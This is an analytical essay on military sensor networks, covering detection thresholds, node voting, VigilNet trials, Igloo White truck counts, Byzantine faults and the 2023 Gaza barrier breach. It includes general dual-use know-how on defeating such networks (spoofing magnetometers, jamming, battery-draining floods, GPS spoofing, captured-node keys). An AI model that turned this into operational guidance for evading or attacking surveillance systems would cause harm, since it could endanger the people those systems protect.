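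The tracker also solved only the easier half of the problem, which was locating friendly vehicles that report their own positions. Someone still has to find the enemy, identify him and keep watching him. In 2003 much of that information did not reach battalions, the smaller units that did much of the fighting. Brigade headquarters could view satellite pictures and detailed drone images, but battalions could not. A battalion commander might know the position of every tracker-equipped American vehicle nearby without knowing what enemy forces were across the next bridge.

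Limited network capacity was part of the reason. A position report contains only a few numbers, while an image contains millions, and some commanders had to share a single channel and wait for it to become free. The shortage lasted well beyond the invasion. *Army Network-Enabled Operations* (Bonds, Peters and colleagues, 2012) still recommended that the Army extend its network to lower levels.

Where drone pictures did arrive, they could make people overconfident. Wilson reports that planners trusted cameras that could see through darkness and rain so much that they often skipped rehearsals and contingency planning for raids. This saved time but left soldiers less prepared for anything the cameras had missed.

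### Many cheap sensors against a few expensive ones

Supporters of sensor networks also claim that many cheap sensors close to a target can do better than a few expensive ones far away. This claim is separate from the argument for network-centric warfare, which would apply equally to a few expensive radars. Its physical basis is that the intensity of sound spreading freely in all directions falls with the square of distance, so a microphone one kilometre from a drone receives about 100 times the sound intensity that a microphone ten kilometres away does.

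Short range has a price, though. If each sensor covers a circle of radius R, the least that an army must spend on sensors to cover an area A is:

cost = price of one sensor × A / (πR²)

Halving the range of each sensor quadruples the number needed to cover an area. A cheap sensor with a tenth of the range of an expensive one therefore has to cost less than a hundredth as much to save money.

The United States scattered sensors along supply routes in Laos during the Vietnam War. Ukraine has since built a national acoustic network, known as Sky Fortress, that listens for the engines of attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. In 2024 General James Hecker, then the US Air Force's commander in Europe, said that it had almost 10,000 sensors costing about $400 to $500 each. Each was essentially a microphone and a mobile phone on a pole. Computers combined the sensors' reports into tracks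 and sent these to mobile teams with anti-aircraft guns.

At those prices, the sensors for the whole country cost $4 million to $5 million, not counting installation, data links and repairs. If 10,000 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres, each would have to cover 60 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 4.4 kilometres.

Even on flat ground, a radar on a ten-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 100 metres beyond about 54 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At Ukraine's average density, about 150 acoustic sensors could cover a circle of that radius for around $75,000. An air-defence radar costs far more, and hills and buildings would leave gaps in its coverage. The claim for cheap sensors looks sound for low, slow, noisy drones, but it does not extend to targets that are high, quiet or supersonic.

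Hecker also said that the Ukrainians had shot down 80 of the 84 drones in one raid with the network's help. This is a very good result, but it comes from a single raid chosen by an admirer of the system. It doesn't show how many drones the gun crews would have hit using radar and spotters alone, or how the network performed in less successful raids.

Russia has since changed its tactics, and during 2025 it sent many drones in at 2,000 metres or higher, out of range of the machine guns that many of the mobile teams used. Sound from a higher drone is also fainter and takes longer to reach the sensors. It takes about nine seconds to travel three kilometres, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves about 440 metres in that time. Software can correct for the delay if the drone holds its course, but the machine guns still lacked the range, and Ukraine turned increasingly to interceptor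 drones, which can climb to the target.

The number of drones also grew, to more than 800 in a single night in September 2025. At a success rate of 80 in 84, about 38 of them would have got through. Even so, Bondar and Mande still listed acoustic arrays among the inputs to Ukraine's Delta software in 2026. A warning is less useful when the guns cannot reach the drone, so the network is hard to judge by interceptions alone.

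### From sensor to weapon in seconds

Armies and their suppliers now advertise speed more than any other benefit. Coordinating an attack on a target took up to four days in 1991 and about 45 minutes in 2003, according to figures Wilson takes from a trade newspaper. After an exercise in Arizona in 2020, the US Army said it had cut sensor-to-weapon time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

The Army's current project, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to replace separate command programs with shared data and common software. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril a contract worth just under $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The division began testing it that September at its home base, Fort Carson in Colorado, including in artillery fire. The Army and its contractor promote faster fire missions as one of the benefits. But a time recorded on a familiar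 range, with the supplier's engineers close by, would be weak evidence of how long a tired staff would need under jamming, with several possible targets and civilians nearby.

These claims usually give one number for a process with several parts. *The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness* (Porche and Wilson, 2006) separates three of them: sensing, communicating, and interpreting and reacting to the data. Aiming the weapon and the flight of the shell also take time.

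Suppose a ground sensor needs five seconds to detect and classify a truck, and its report takes two seconds to reach headquarters. An officer then spends eight minutes confirming what the truck is, checking for friendly troops and civilians, choosing a weapon and approving the attack. The gun crew takes a minute to aim, and the shell flies for 45 seconds. The total is just under ten minutes. A network that transmitted instantly would save two seconds. If the officer took ten seconds instead of eight minutes, the total would fall to about two minutes.

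A time of 20 seconds would be impossible in this example unless the clock stopped before the gun crew aimed. That measurement could still be useful, but only if the clock for the older figure of 20 minutes stopped at the same point. To compare the two fairly, a tester would need to record when the sensor detected the target, when a person first saw the report, when that person approved the attack and when the weapon hit. The tester should also count attacks on the wrong target, because a staff can go faster by checking less.

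Transmission time and decision time affect each other. In tests of a faster airborne network, sending current images to and from the cockpit helped aircrew and a controller on the ground agree on what they were looking at. In a scenario set in Baghdad, they still checked the target but no longer had to describe a crowded city to each other by radio, and they agreed 7 minutes and 10 seconds sooner on average than with Link 16.

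Such time savings leave the decision with a person and make it easier. Software can save more time in the same way by finding the nearest available gun or checking a target against the known positions of friendly troops. Once those delays are gone, a person spends most of the remaining time deciding whether to attack. To cut the process from minutes to a few seconds, an army has to shorten that judgment or have a commander make it in advance by setting limits within which the network may act.

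## How a network decides that a target is there

A commander who lets a network act only against vehicles relies on software to tell a vehicle from a gust of wind. The software may have to make four separate judgments. Detection decides whether anything is there. Classification sorts it into a type, such as person or vehicle. Identification establishes which particular object it is, or which side it belongs to. Tracking follows its position over time. A network can do some of these well and others not at all.

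### Telling a soldier from a vehicle

Arora, Dutta and colleagues (2004), in *A line in the sand*, describe a network that DARPA funded to distinguish unarmed people, soldiers and vehicles. It used two kinds of sensor. Small radars detected anything that moved, while magnetometers, which measure the magnetic field around them, detected only objects containing iron or steel. A vehicle contains far more steel than a rifle, so more nodes sense it at once. The software labelled each target by three rules:

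- Person: movement but no steel.
- Soldier: movement and steel, sensed by fewer than 14 nodes.
- Vehicle: movement and steel, sensed by 14 nodes or more.

These rules do not establish who a person is, so they might count a farmer with a steel hoe, or one of the commander's own troops, as a soldier. If the magnetic reports get lost, the software labels a soldier an unarmed person. The designers also assumed that everything entering the area belonged to one of the three classes, so they did not account for deer or cattle.

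One network's specification allowed it to mistake fewer than 1 percent of soldiers for unarmed people, but up to 9 percent of unarmed people for soldiers. That makes sense for a network that alerts guards, because a wasted patrol usually does less harm than a missed attack. If someone connected the network to a gun, the same error rate would expose up to 9 percent of unarmed people to fire meant for soldiers.

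### Where to set the threshold

A node's readings vary even when nothing is nearby, because wind shakes the node, the sun warms its circuits, and its own radio interferes with the sensor. Its detection threshold has to allow for this variation.

Gu, Jia and colleagues, in *Lightweight Detection and Classification for Wireless Sensor Networks in Realistic Environments*, explain how the surveillance network VigilNet does this. The software keeps two running averages of each magnetometer's readings:

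new average = w × latest reading + (1 − w) × old average

The fast average uses w = 1/4 and the slow one w = 1/64. A passing car pulls the fast average away from the slow one, and the software declares a detection when the gap exceeds the threshold. A gradual change in temperature moves both averages, so the gap stays small.

Sudden changes in temperature are harder to deal with. Around noon on a cloudy, windy day, sun and shadow alternated over an uncased node, and for about six seconds its readings looked like those of a slow car. Gu and colleagues concluded that software could not distinguish such changes from a slow car, and that the node needed better packaging.

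Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed targets. Suppose a thousand nodes each decide once a minute whether a target is there, and ten intruders a day each pass one node. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and an intruder raises the reading by 4.37 times the noise's standard deviation. The table gives the results for three thresholds, expressed in the same standard deviations.

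| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm per decision | Chance of detecting an intruder | False alarms a day | Intruders detected a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 0.97 | about 8,900 | 9.7 |
| 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 1,440 | 9.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.64 | about 46 | 6.4 |

With the middle threshold, a node is right 99.9 percent of the time when nothing is there. But the network makes 1.44 million decisions a day, almost all of them when nothing is there. It raises about 1,449 alerts a day, of which nine (0.6 percent) are true. An officer who spent two minutes on each alert would need 48 hours to check one day's alerts. She would probably stop checking long before that, and would then be as likely to ignore a true alert as a false one.

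Raising the threshold to 4.0 makes about one alert in eight true, but more than a third of intruders go undetected. The best setting depends on how much harm false alerts and missed intruders each do, so choosing it is partly a commander's decision, even if an engineer enters the number. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires better evidence, from a more sensitive sensor, a node closer to the target, or several nodes together.

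Real noise also does not follow a normal distribution exactly. In early experiments, Arora and colleagues found more extreme spikes than such a distribution would produce. Some spikes came in clusters, and the pattern changed over time. A threshold calculated to give one false alarm in a thousand decisions may therefore give many more when the noise is worse.

One remedy is an adjustable threshold, like the one researchers applied to the Twentynine Palms recordings. VigilNet's infrared motion sensors react to swaying grass, which causes a lot of noise on hot, windy days and little on cold, dry days. The software continually estimates the noise level and sets the threshold at 1.5 times that level. A higher threshold on a windy day also makes the network miss fainter targets, and an enemy who knows this can wait for wind before approaching.

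### Requiring several nodes to agree

Now put the thousand nodes into 200 groups of five, and let a group raise an alert only if at least three of its nodes detect something in the same minute. If p is the chance that one node reports a target, and the nodes' errors are independent, then:

chance that a group reports = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five nodes report. When no intruder is present, p is 0.001 and the group's chance of a false alarm is about one in 100 million. When an intruder is near all five nodes, p is 0.9 and the group detects the intruder with probability 0.99. The 200 groups make 288,000 decisions a day, so they would raise a false alarm about once a year. They would also miss fewer intruders than single nodes.

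This improvement requires more nodes at each place. In the original example, each intruder passed only one node, and a group in which only one node can sense him will almost never produce three reports. All five nodes must be close enough together to sense the same intruder, so the army must either watch 200 places instead of 1,000 or buy 5,000 nodes.

In VigilNet, the nodes near a target form a group, and the group's leader sends a combined report onward only if enough different nodes have contributed. Gu and colleagues tested several minimum numbers with 37 nodes in an outdoor car park. They deliberately set the motion sensors' thresholds very low and, at the start, made the nodes' lights blink, which disturbs the magnetometers. Later they drove a car through.

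When one node's report was enough, the network sent 29 false reports in the first 32 seconds, which the researchers blamed mainly on disturbances that affected many nodes. It sent 36 more in the next three minutes, from scattered causes. The base computer reported targets that did not exist. Requiring two nodes to agree removed all the false reports from scattered causes but only some of those from shared disturbances. Requiring three or four removed every false report, and the network still classified the car correctly. Requiring five also removed every report about the car.

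### When one cause affects every node

The calculation for groups of five is valid only if the nodes' errors are independent, and outdoors they often aren't. Rain or a gust of wind can trigger all five nodes at once. If only a tenth of each node's false alarms come from something that triggers its whole group, the chance of a group false alarm in any given minute rises from one in 100 million to about one in 10,000, and the network raises 29 false alarms a day instead of one a year.

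A storm is worse. If it gives every node a 50% chance of a false alarm in any minute, half the groups will raise one each minute, or 6,000 an hour. Gu and colleagues warn that a storm or a bug in the sensor software can make an entire network send large numbers of false reports. Requiring nodes to agree can reduce these but cannot be relied on to remove them, because nodes affected by the same storm or bug can agree on a false report.

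An enemy can produce the same effect on purpose without capturing any nodes. If a man drags a sheet of steel past all five magnetometers, each one correctly reports that steel has gone by, so requiring all five to agree would not expose the trick.

Misses can share a cause too. The detection probability of 0.99 assumes that each node independently has a 10 percent chance of missing an intruder. If the nodes instead miss one intruder in ten because he carries no steel, all five magnetometers will miss him, and the group will detect nine intruders in ten, no better than a single node.

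Mixing different kinds of sensor helps, because a man without steel still gives off heat, and wind does not create a magnetic field. But it does not prevent every false alarm. Gu and colleagues give the example of a bird landing on a node and shaking it, which can trigger both the infrared sensor and the magnetometer. Nodes a few metres away would not react, so in that case requiring agreement between nodes works better than requiring agreement between the sensors on one node.

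### When fusion merges or splits targets

Fusion can also go wrong when every detection is correct. If a new report comes from within 60 metres of a target that VigilNet's base computer is already tracking, the computer assigns the report to that target. Otherwise it starts a new one. Too large a distance merges two trucks into one and too small a distance splits one truck into two, so an officer counting a convoy from the display could count too few trucks or too many.

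Two people walking together appear as one. When a person and a vehicle come close to each other, the groups of nodes detecting them merge, and the network reports only a vehicle until they separate, because the designers chose to show the more threatening class. This matters little to a guard, but an officer deciding whether to fire on the vehicle would not learn from the display that someone was standing beside it.

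### Trials with 90, 1,000 and 200 nodes

In 2003, Arora and colleagues repeatedly deployed about 90 nodes at three sites in Ohio and Florida, including MacDill Air Force Base. In the main layout, 78 nodes with magnetometers and 12 with radars covered an area of 60 by 25 feet. At that density, covering a square kilometre would take about 560,000 magnetometers.

The team aimed for the network to detect more than 95 percent of targets with a false-alarm probability below 10 percent. The most informative measurements concern classification. A soldier triggered about 12 magnetometers on average and a car about 44. If the software could have counted every detection, it would almost never have confused the two.

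However, the reports had to reach the software by radio. A car triggers so many nodes at once that their messages collide, so the network lost a larger share of reports about cars than about soldiers. In one set of runs, each node sent its message once and the software waited five seconds before deciding. It could then label more than 99 percent of vehicles correctly only by also mislabeling 69 percent of soldiers as vehicles.

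At first, sending each message up to three times made this worse. With the same five-second wait, the extra traffic reduced the average count for a car to 7.7, close to the soldier's 6.4. Waiting 15 seconds let more of the repeated messages arrive and gave the clearest separation, although only about half of all detections got through. The repeats added 13 seconds of delay and took the system beyond its specified limit of 15 seconds. In 13 seconds, a vehicle moving at 25 kilometres an hour, the top speed the designers allowed for, travels 90 metres, which is five times the length of the 18-metre test area.

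Network size also affected reliability: the messaging software delivered more than 95 percent of messages in tests with 9 to 16 nodes but only about half with 100. A test on a dozen nodes would have badly misled the buyer about how well the full network could classify targets.

The successor project, ExScal, was much larger. According to *ExScal* (Arora, Ramnath and Ertin, 2005), the project placed more than 1,000 sensor nodes and over 200 radio nodes with greater capabilities in an area of 1.3 kilometres by 300 metres in Florida in December 2004. Each sensor node had to cover about 390 square metres, compared with less than two for each magnetometer in the earlier trial. *Design of a wireless sensor network platform* (2005) describes the original goal of 10,000 nodes over ten square kilometres, each running for almost 1,000 hours, or six weeks, on two AA batteries.

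According to the project presentation *ExScal Backbone Network Architecture* (2005), the team added the larger radios because the sensor nodes alone could not deliver reports reliably or quickly enough. Even so, an engineer who developed the classification and tracking software writes in West Virginia University's *ExScal* that an unreliable network hampered both. The project proved that a team could install and run a thousand nodes, but not that the nodes could classify intruders accurately.

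VigilNet's trials took place at an airfield in July and December 2004, with 200 nodes. In two runs, the network detected and correctly classified all ten targets that crossed it. The nodes and group leaders produced 29 false reports, but the base computer filtered out every one by ignoring targets with too few reports. In tests with vehicles, speed estimates ranged from 7.5 percent too low to 15 percent too high.

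Ten correct classifications out of ten is encouraging, but the sample is small. A network that classified three targets in four correctly would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. The two runs lasted a total of 17 minutes, and a network that raised a false alarm every ten minutes on average, or 144 a day, would have nearly one chance in five of raising none in that time. The targets also crossed in straight lines, which a real infiltrator has no reason to do.

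None of these results comes from a network that had been in the field for months. Vicaire, He and colleagues (2009) report in *Achieving Long-Term Surveillance in VigilNet* that the military requires a network to last three to six months, while one with every node awake would last about four days. They extended the lifetime to 200 days by keeping only a few nodes awake as sentries, switching the sentries on and off, and letting whole sections of the network sleep in turn. A car following a road would still have to pass through an awake section.

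The 200-day lifetime comes from a simulation of 10,000 nodes that used power measurements from real nodes. "Lifetime" means the period in which the network still detects targets with 90 percent probability, so one target in ten could go undetected while the network counted as working. Sleeping nodes also cannot confirm a sentry's report until something wakes them, so the methods that save battery power interfere with those that remove false alarms.

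### Classifiers that learn from recordings

Engineers wrote the 14-node rule by hand. A learned classifier derives its rule from labelled recordings, which can capture differences that nobody would think to write down. Arora and colleagues describe an existing design in which each node runs its own pattern classifier and sends only its result and an estimate of how likely that result is to be right. A central node combines the results. This uses little radio capacity but a lot of each node's computing power.

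A classifier can score well on recordings that resemble its training data and badly elsewhere. Ground vibrations change with the composition of the soil, so a classifier trained in a desert may have learned only the vibrations a truck makes in sand. Engineers can miss this problem if they cut a recording of one truck's journey into short slices and use some for training and others for testing, because the training and test signals are then almost the same. A fairer test would keep a whole site, season or model of vehicle out of the training data.

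Voting offers little protection if all five nodes run the same software, because when one of them mistakes an unfamiliar tractor for an armoured vehicle, the others will probably make the same mistake. Software with only three labels will also give one of them to the tractor unless its designers have added an "unknown" option. A commander would want to know the error rate on unfamiliar vehicles and in unfamiliar weather before letting such a network act on its own classifications.

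### Operation Igloo White

The largest wartime use of automatic ground sensors took place more than 30 years before the VigilNet trials. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and paths through Laos. North Vietnamese trucks moved at night and under thick jungle cover, and the United States could not send large ground forces into Laos, which was officially neutral. From 1967 to 1973, the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, which used sensors to locate the trucks for bombing.

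The idea grew out of disappointment with the bombing of North Vietnam. *Igloo White*, John Correll's history in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, looked for an alternative and took up a law professor's suggestion of a barrier. Scientists worked out the details, and a secret Pentagon agency got whatever it asked for to build the system. One rejected plan would have trained pigeons to carry explosives to North Vietnamese trucks. One problem was that the pigeons, like seismic sensors, could not tell a communist truck from any other.

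According to Correll, aircraft dropped 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some buried themselves in the ground and detected vibrations, while others hung in the jungle canopy and picked up sound. The Vietnam War Commemoration, an official history programme, also lists electromagnetic and infrared types, and says American forces used sensors at the battle of Khe Sanh as well as on the trail. The batteries ran out, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacement sensors.

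The sensors' radios were too weak to reach a headquarters. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, aircraft circled overhead to pick up the signals and relay them to Task Force Alpha's Infiltration Surveillance Center. Staff at the centre, in Nakhon Phanom, Thailand, used large IBM computers to search the signals for patterns.

Aircraft laid the sensors in strings along the roads, so that a convoy would trigger them one after another. If two sensors 200 metres apart responded 24 seconds apart, the trucks were moving at about 30 kilometres an hour, and the order of the signals gave their direction. Staff could predict when the convoy would reach a point farther along and pass the prediction to strike aircraft. The strings also helped staff recognize false alarms, because thunder would trigger several sensors at almost the same moment.

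Jets sometimes bombed the predicted point without seeing the trucks. Gunships, which are transport aircraft armed with cannon, used their own night-vision equipment to find and fire on individual vehicles. The network supplied the place and time, while people planned and carried out the attacks. Commonly quoted estimates put the system's cost at about $1 billion a year.

### Counting destroyed trucks

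The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the 1970–71 dry season alone. Critics pointed out that this was more trucks than North Vietnam was thought to have. According to an Air Force Magazine account quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *USAF Operation Igloo White*, reports from the CIA's agents on the enemy side contradicted the claims, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency adopted a formula that discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent.

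The analysts' discount would reduce 20,000 trucks to 5,000. If the system cost $1 billion that year, each truck cost $50,000 by the Air Force's count and $200,000 by the analysts', excluding any strike costs not covered by the $1 billion. But the 5,000 is also an estimate. The magazine calls the discount arbitrary and says that aircrews tended to claim too much, while intelligence staff tended to confirm too little.

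The pilots' figures were open to doubt even if every pilot reported honestly. A pilot at night saw a flash or a fire, which might have come from a truck, its cargo or a fuel drum beside the road. A damaged truck could be driving again after a few days' repair, and a second crew could then count it again. Photographs taken the next day often showed far fewer wrecks than the claims implied, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" removed the wrecks before dawn.

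North Vietnamese troops knew about the sensors. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, repeats stories that they moved the devices or drove trucks in circles around them to imitate a large convoy, but says nobody has verified these stories. Both tricks are plausible because a seismic sensor detects vibration and cannot distinguish ten trucks from one truck passing ten times. Supporters of the system could answer that a sequence of signals along a string of sensors is harder to fake than signals from one sensor. Whether or not the sensors were fooled, the trucks kept moving, and in 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with hundreds of tanks.

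The disputed truck counts do not show that Igloo White's sensors failed. A network can detect a truck and prompt a strike even if nobody can later establish what the strike did. Igloo White probably let many trucks pass without an alert, especially on roads without sensors, but the Air Force and the CIA disagreed mostly about the effects of the strikes. Better detection would have directed more aircraft to more convoys without making the kill figures any more reliable.

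Comparing sensor strings could not answer the question either. Suppose 100 trucks pass a first string that detects every one, and a second string farther south detects 80. The missing 20 may have been destroyed, or they may be hidden under trees until the next night or on a side road that nobody has found. They may also have passed the second string undetected if it detects only 80 percent of trucks. To choose between these explanations, the Air Force needed other evidence, such as daylight photographs or reports from someone on the ground.

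Seismic and acoustic sensors respond to vehicles that are moving or running their engines. After a strike, they detect nothing from either a destroyed truck or an undamaged one parked with its engine off. If software had counted a strike as successful whenever the sensors went quiet, it could have recorded undamaged trucks as destroyed.

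## How the network itself fails

Wind or thunder can cause false alarms even when every node works as intended. Nodes also break and run out of power, and the enemy can capture them. A commander who has delegated a decision to a network needs to know what the network will do when this happens.

### Reliability and safety

In 2001, the National Research Council defined reliability as the likelihood that a system will meet its specification under given conditions for a given time. Safety is the ability to operate without causing an accident or an unacceptable loss. Improving reliability may not improve safety, and can even reduce it.

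A perfectly reliable sensor network can still be unsafe if its specification is unsafe. Suppose a network around a camp controls a gun and is specified to fire at anyone who crosses the fence line after midnight. For a year it detects every crossing and the gun never jams. Then a patrol returns early by an unplanned route, and the gun fires on it, as specified. Better batteries and radios would only have made the gun more certain to fire. The committee cited research on accidents with computer-controlled systems, which found that in almost every case the software had met its specification and the specification was unsafe.

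Suppose the network only alerts guards, and its nodes often fail. These failures do no harm as long as each dead node appears as a gap on the display and a sentry walks out to cover it. But if the camp has cut its sentries because the sensors seemed good enough, a dead node leaves a stretch of fence unwatched.

### Lost power, jamming and capture

Batteries run down unevenly because some nodes relay more reports than others. Suppose 20 nodes stand in a line, and each passes its own reports and those of the nodes behind it towards a base at one end. If every node generates one report an hour, the farthest node transmits once an hour and the nearest transmits 20 times. The nearest node will probably fail first, cutting off the other 19 while they still have power. A second route around each relay prevents this cutoff but requires more nodes.

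An enemy can drain a node's battery by sending it messages, because receiving them uses energy. When an attacker floods an ordinary computer with meaningless requests, the damage usually stops growing when the flood ends, but as the committee pointed out, a battery-powered node never gets the lost energy back. VigilNet would last only about four days with every node awake, so an attacker who kept them all awake for one day would use about a quarter of their charge.

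A jammer transmits noise on the network's frequencies so that receivers can't pick out the nodes' reports. The nodes keep sensing, but headquarters stops receiving reports from a whole area at once. This suggests jamming, since batteries rarely run out at the same moment.

False position signals are harder to notice. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. The receiver then calculates the wrong position or time without warning. Software can reject a false position for a buried sensor, because soldiers recorded where they planted it. A truck moves, so the software needs to check its reported position against its speed and heading. If a false signal shifts the truck's symbol by 500 metres, an officer checking for friendly troops before approving artillery fire may see empty ground where the truck is.

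An enemy who captures a node may extract the secret keys it uses to encrypt or sign messages. He can then send false reports that pass every check of their origin. The committee warned that even equipment as ordinary as a food store could cause serious security problems if an attacker took it over while it was part of a larger military network.

### Silent nodes and false reports

A component that stops working is often the easiest failure to handle, because users or other components can detect and isolate it. Engineers call it a Byzantine fault when a component sends wrong information. This is much harder to handle, because working components can act on that information.

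The groups of five nodes described earlier illustrate the difference. Three nodes had to agree before a group raised an alert. Each working node detects a nearby intruder with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm in one minute out of a thousand. The table gives the results for one group, assuming the working nodes make errors independently.

| Condition of the group | Chance of detecting an intruder | Average time between false alarms |
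|---|---|---|
| All five work, and three must agree | 0.99 | 190 years |
| Two are silent, and the software now requires two of the other three to agree | 0.97 | 230 days |
| Two always report that nothing is there | 0.73 | 1,900 years |
| Two always report a target | 0.999 | 5.6 hours |

In a group of five nodes, three might have to agree before the group reports a target. If the software detects that two nodes are dead, it can lower that number, and the group still works well. If two captured nodes always report that nothing is there, the other three must all detect the intruder, and more than a quarter of intruders get through. If the two captured nodes always report a target, one ordinary false alarm from any other node is enough to make the group report one. Software could soon exclude a node that reported a target every minute, but a captured node might send false reports only on the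 night of an attack.

A silent node is easy to handle only if somebody notices it. Regular messages to confirm that a node works may use more energy than it can spare, and a node that sleeps to save power looks the same as a dead one. If two nodes die unnoticed and the software still requires three to agree, the probability of detection falls to 0.73, the same as if the two were reporting that nothing was there. If one more node dies, the group cannot raise an alert. The National Research Council warned that users who do not know a system has used up its spare parts may trust it as much as ever and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

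### How many nodes it takes to agree

Voting of this kind relies on a trusted computer that hears from each node directly. Such a computer needs 2f + 1 nodes to outvote f faulty ones, provided that the working nodes all report the same thing. Nodes that must agree among themselves, without a trusted computer, need more. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that if messages are unsigned, the total number of nodes n must satisfy:

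n ≥ 3f + 1

Here f is the number of nodes that may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. A network needs four nodes in total to tolerate one such node, and seven to tolerate two.

Three nodes are not enough to tolerate one faulty node. Suppose A sends a detection report to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "truck", but C reports receiving "nothing". Either C is faulty and has changed A's message, or A is faulty and sent them different messages. B receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so no rule can identify the faulty node. If A also sends its report to a fourth node, D, then B, C and D can share the versions they received and each take the majority. If A is faulty, all three see the same versions and reach the same answer. If one of the others is faulty, the two correct versions form the majority.

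This result guarantees that the working nodes agree, but they can agree on a false report, such as identifying a man dragging a sheet of steel as a truck. It assumes that messages between working nodes arrive, which jamming prevents, and that each receiver knows which node sent a message, which fails if an enemy uses one stolen node to impersonate ten. Designers must also choose f in advance, but one bad software update can make every node faulty. Signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 nodes, because the other nodes can detect any change to a signed message. But an enemy who has a captured node's key can still use it to sign false reports.

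### Software updates and joined systems

An army can repair thousands of nodes by sending them new software over the radio, but the same channel can spread a mistake to all of them at once or carry an enemy's code. Nodes can refuse software that lacks a valid signature, though small ones may not have the memory, computing power or energy to check. The check can also disable a node. The National Research Council described a simple virus that only attaches itself to files. Legitimate software altered this way fails the check, and a node that refuses to run it is out of action.

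A cautious army would update a few nodes first and watch them before updating the rest. But until every node was updated, the network would run two versions at once, a combination that engineers may never have tested.

Joining two working networks can produce errors that neither had alone. Suppose network A detects something that has a 50 percent chance of being a tank and reports it to network B, which adds the report to its own display and sends it back. If A's software counts the returned report as a second, independent sighting, its confidence can jump even though nobody has seen anything new. For example, if the first report raised the probability of a tank from 10 to 50 percent, a ninefold increase in the odds, counting it again would raise the odds ninefold again, to a probability of 90 percent. To prevent this, every report needs a label that shows which sensor made it and when, and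 both networks must keep the label.

Joined networks also compete for the same radio channels. The committee noted that a popular new service on the internet can cause congestion that slows other services. If a brigade adds drone video to a channel that carries position reports, the positions may be older when they arrive, even though the position software hasn't changed.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

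Each of the 75 nodes at Twentynine Palms could be working or dead, which gives 2⁷⁵ possible combinations, or about 38 sextillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than a billion years, even without accounting for weather, jamming and false reports. The worst design flaws often appear only when someone combines features or uses them in unusual ways, so testing each feature on its own can miss them. Test results also go out of date as the network's owner upgrades some nodes and adds others from a different supplier.

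Engineers therefore combine several methods. A simulation can run thousands of nodes and remove them at random, but it includes only the failures that its programmers thought of. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, says that to assess American missile defence it still needs, among other things, simulations whose limitations are well understood and documented. It also supports tests that connect sensors to weapons through any mix of live, recorded and simulated parts. For instance, a real radar could send tracks to a simulated launcher.

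Hazard analysis starts from the losses to avoid. Engineers list the states that could lead to one, design those states out where they can, and turn the remaining dangers into requirements for individual parts. For the gun at the camp, one dangerous state is that a patrol is near the fence and the gun's software has an old position for it. A requirement might be that the gun cannot fire unless every patrol's position is less than 30 seconds old. Hazard analysis catches some dangers that reliability testing misses, because engineers also examine the specification itself. But its conclusions hold only while its assumptions are true, and repeating the whole analysis after every software change is impractical.

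Runtime monitoring software checks the network while it operates. It might count the nodes in each group that still respond, measure how old their reports are, and warn the operator when a group has only one working node to spare. Counting dead nodes is not enough in a network that adapts to losses, because the network may work well without any particular node but fail when a few losses close together leave a gap. Monitoring also uses energy.

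Field trials under attack add an opponent who looks for weaknesses that the designers missed. Testers jam the radios, take nodes apart and send false positions while soldiers try to carry out a mission. These trials are expensive and cover only a few days, and their results depend on how much freedom the organisers give the attackers. They still provide the most relevant evidence about how a network will behave in war.

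### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

More than a thousand Hamas fighters broke through the barrier between Gaza and Israel on the morning of October 7, 2023. PBS describes the barrier as 40 miles long, with a 20-foot fence, surveillance equipment, remote-controlled machine guns and an underground concrete layer to block tunnels. Israel had finished upgrading it in 2021, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

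According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, the attackers used cheap drones to disable cameras and weapons while tractors broke through the steel fence in dozens of places. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* also mentions snipers, and says rocket fire forced soldiers to take cover, which left the army unable to see. But Israel Hayom (2025) quotes a source who said Hamas's suicide drones, which crash into their targets, did no significant damage to the border defences. These accounts are compatible if snipers and drones that drop explosives did most of the damage.

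The barrier's parts depended on one another. An operator cannot aim a remote-controlled gun without a camera, so destroying the camera can put an undamaged gun out of action. The cameras also needed people to watch their feeds. Fighters captured seven of the soldiers who did this work at the Nahal Oz army base and took them to Gaza, Israel National News reports. Some cameras went on recording, but their footage was later useful only to investigators. An Israeli colonel reconstructed almost every moment at the base using footage from security cameras, drones, armoured vehicles and the attackers' body cameras, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

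The network had also provided warnings before the attack. An army inquiry found that soldiers watching the border had reported unusual movements, and their reports had reached the division's headquarters, its intelligence officer and regional commanders. According to Israel National News, the failure was in how those officers interpreted the reports. The Jerusalem Post reports that a week before the attack, Hamas blew up a beam that helped support the fence, and the army did not respond. A former adviser told the paper he had suggested an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and try to breach the barrier, but he did not think it ever took place.

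According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Israeli intelligence obtained a document in April 2022, code-named "Jericho Wall", that described the method, with drones and snipers disabling the surveillance cameras under cover of rocket fire. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which an Israeli intelligence sergeant warned senior officers that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out.

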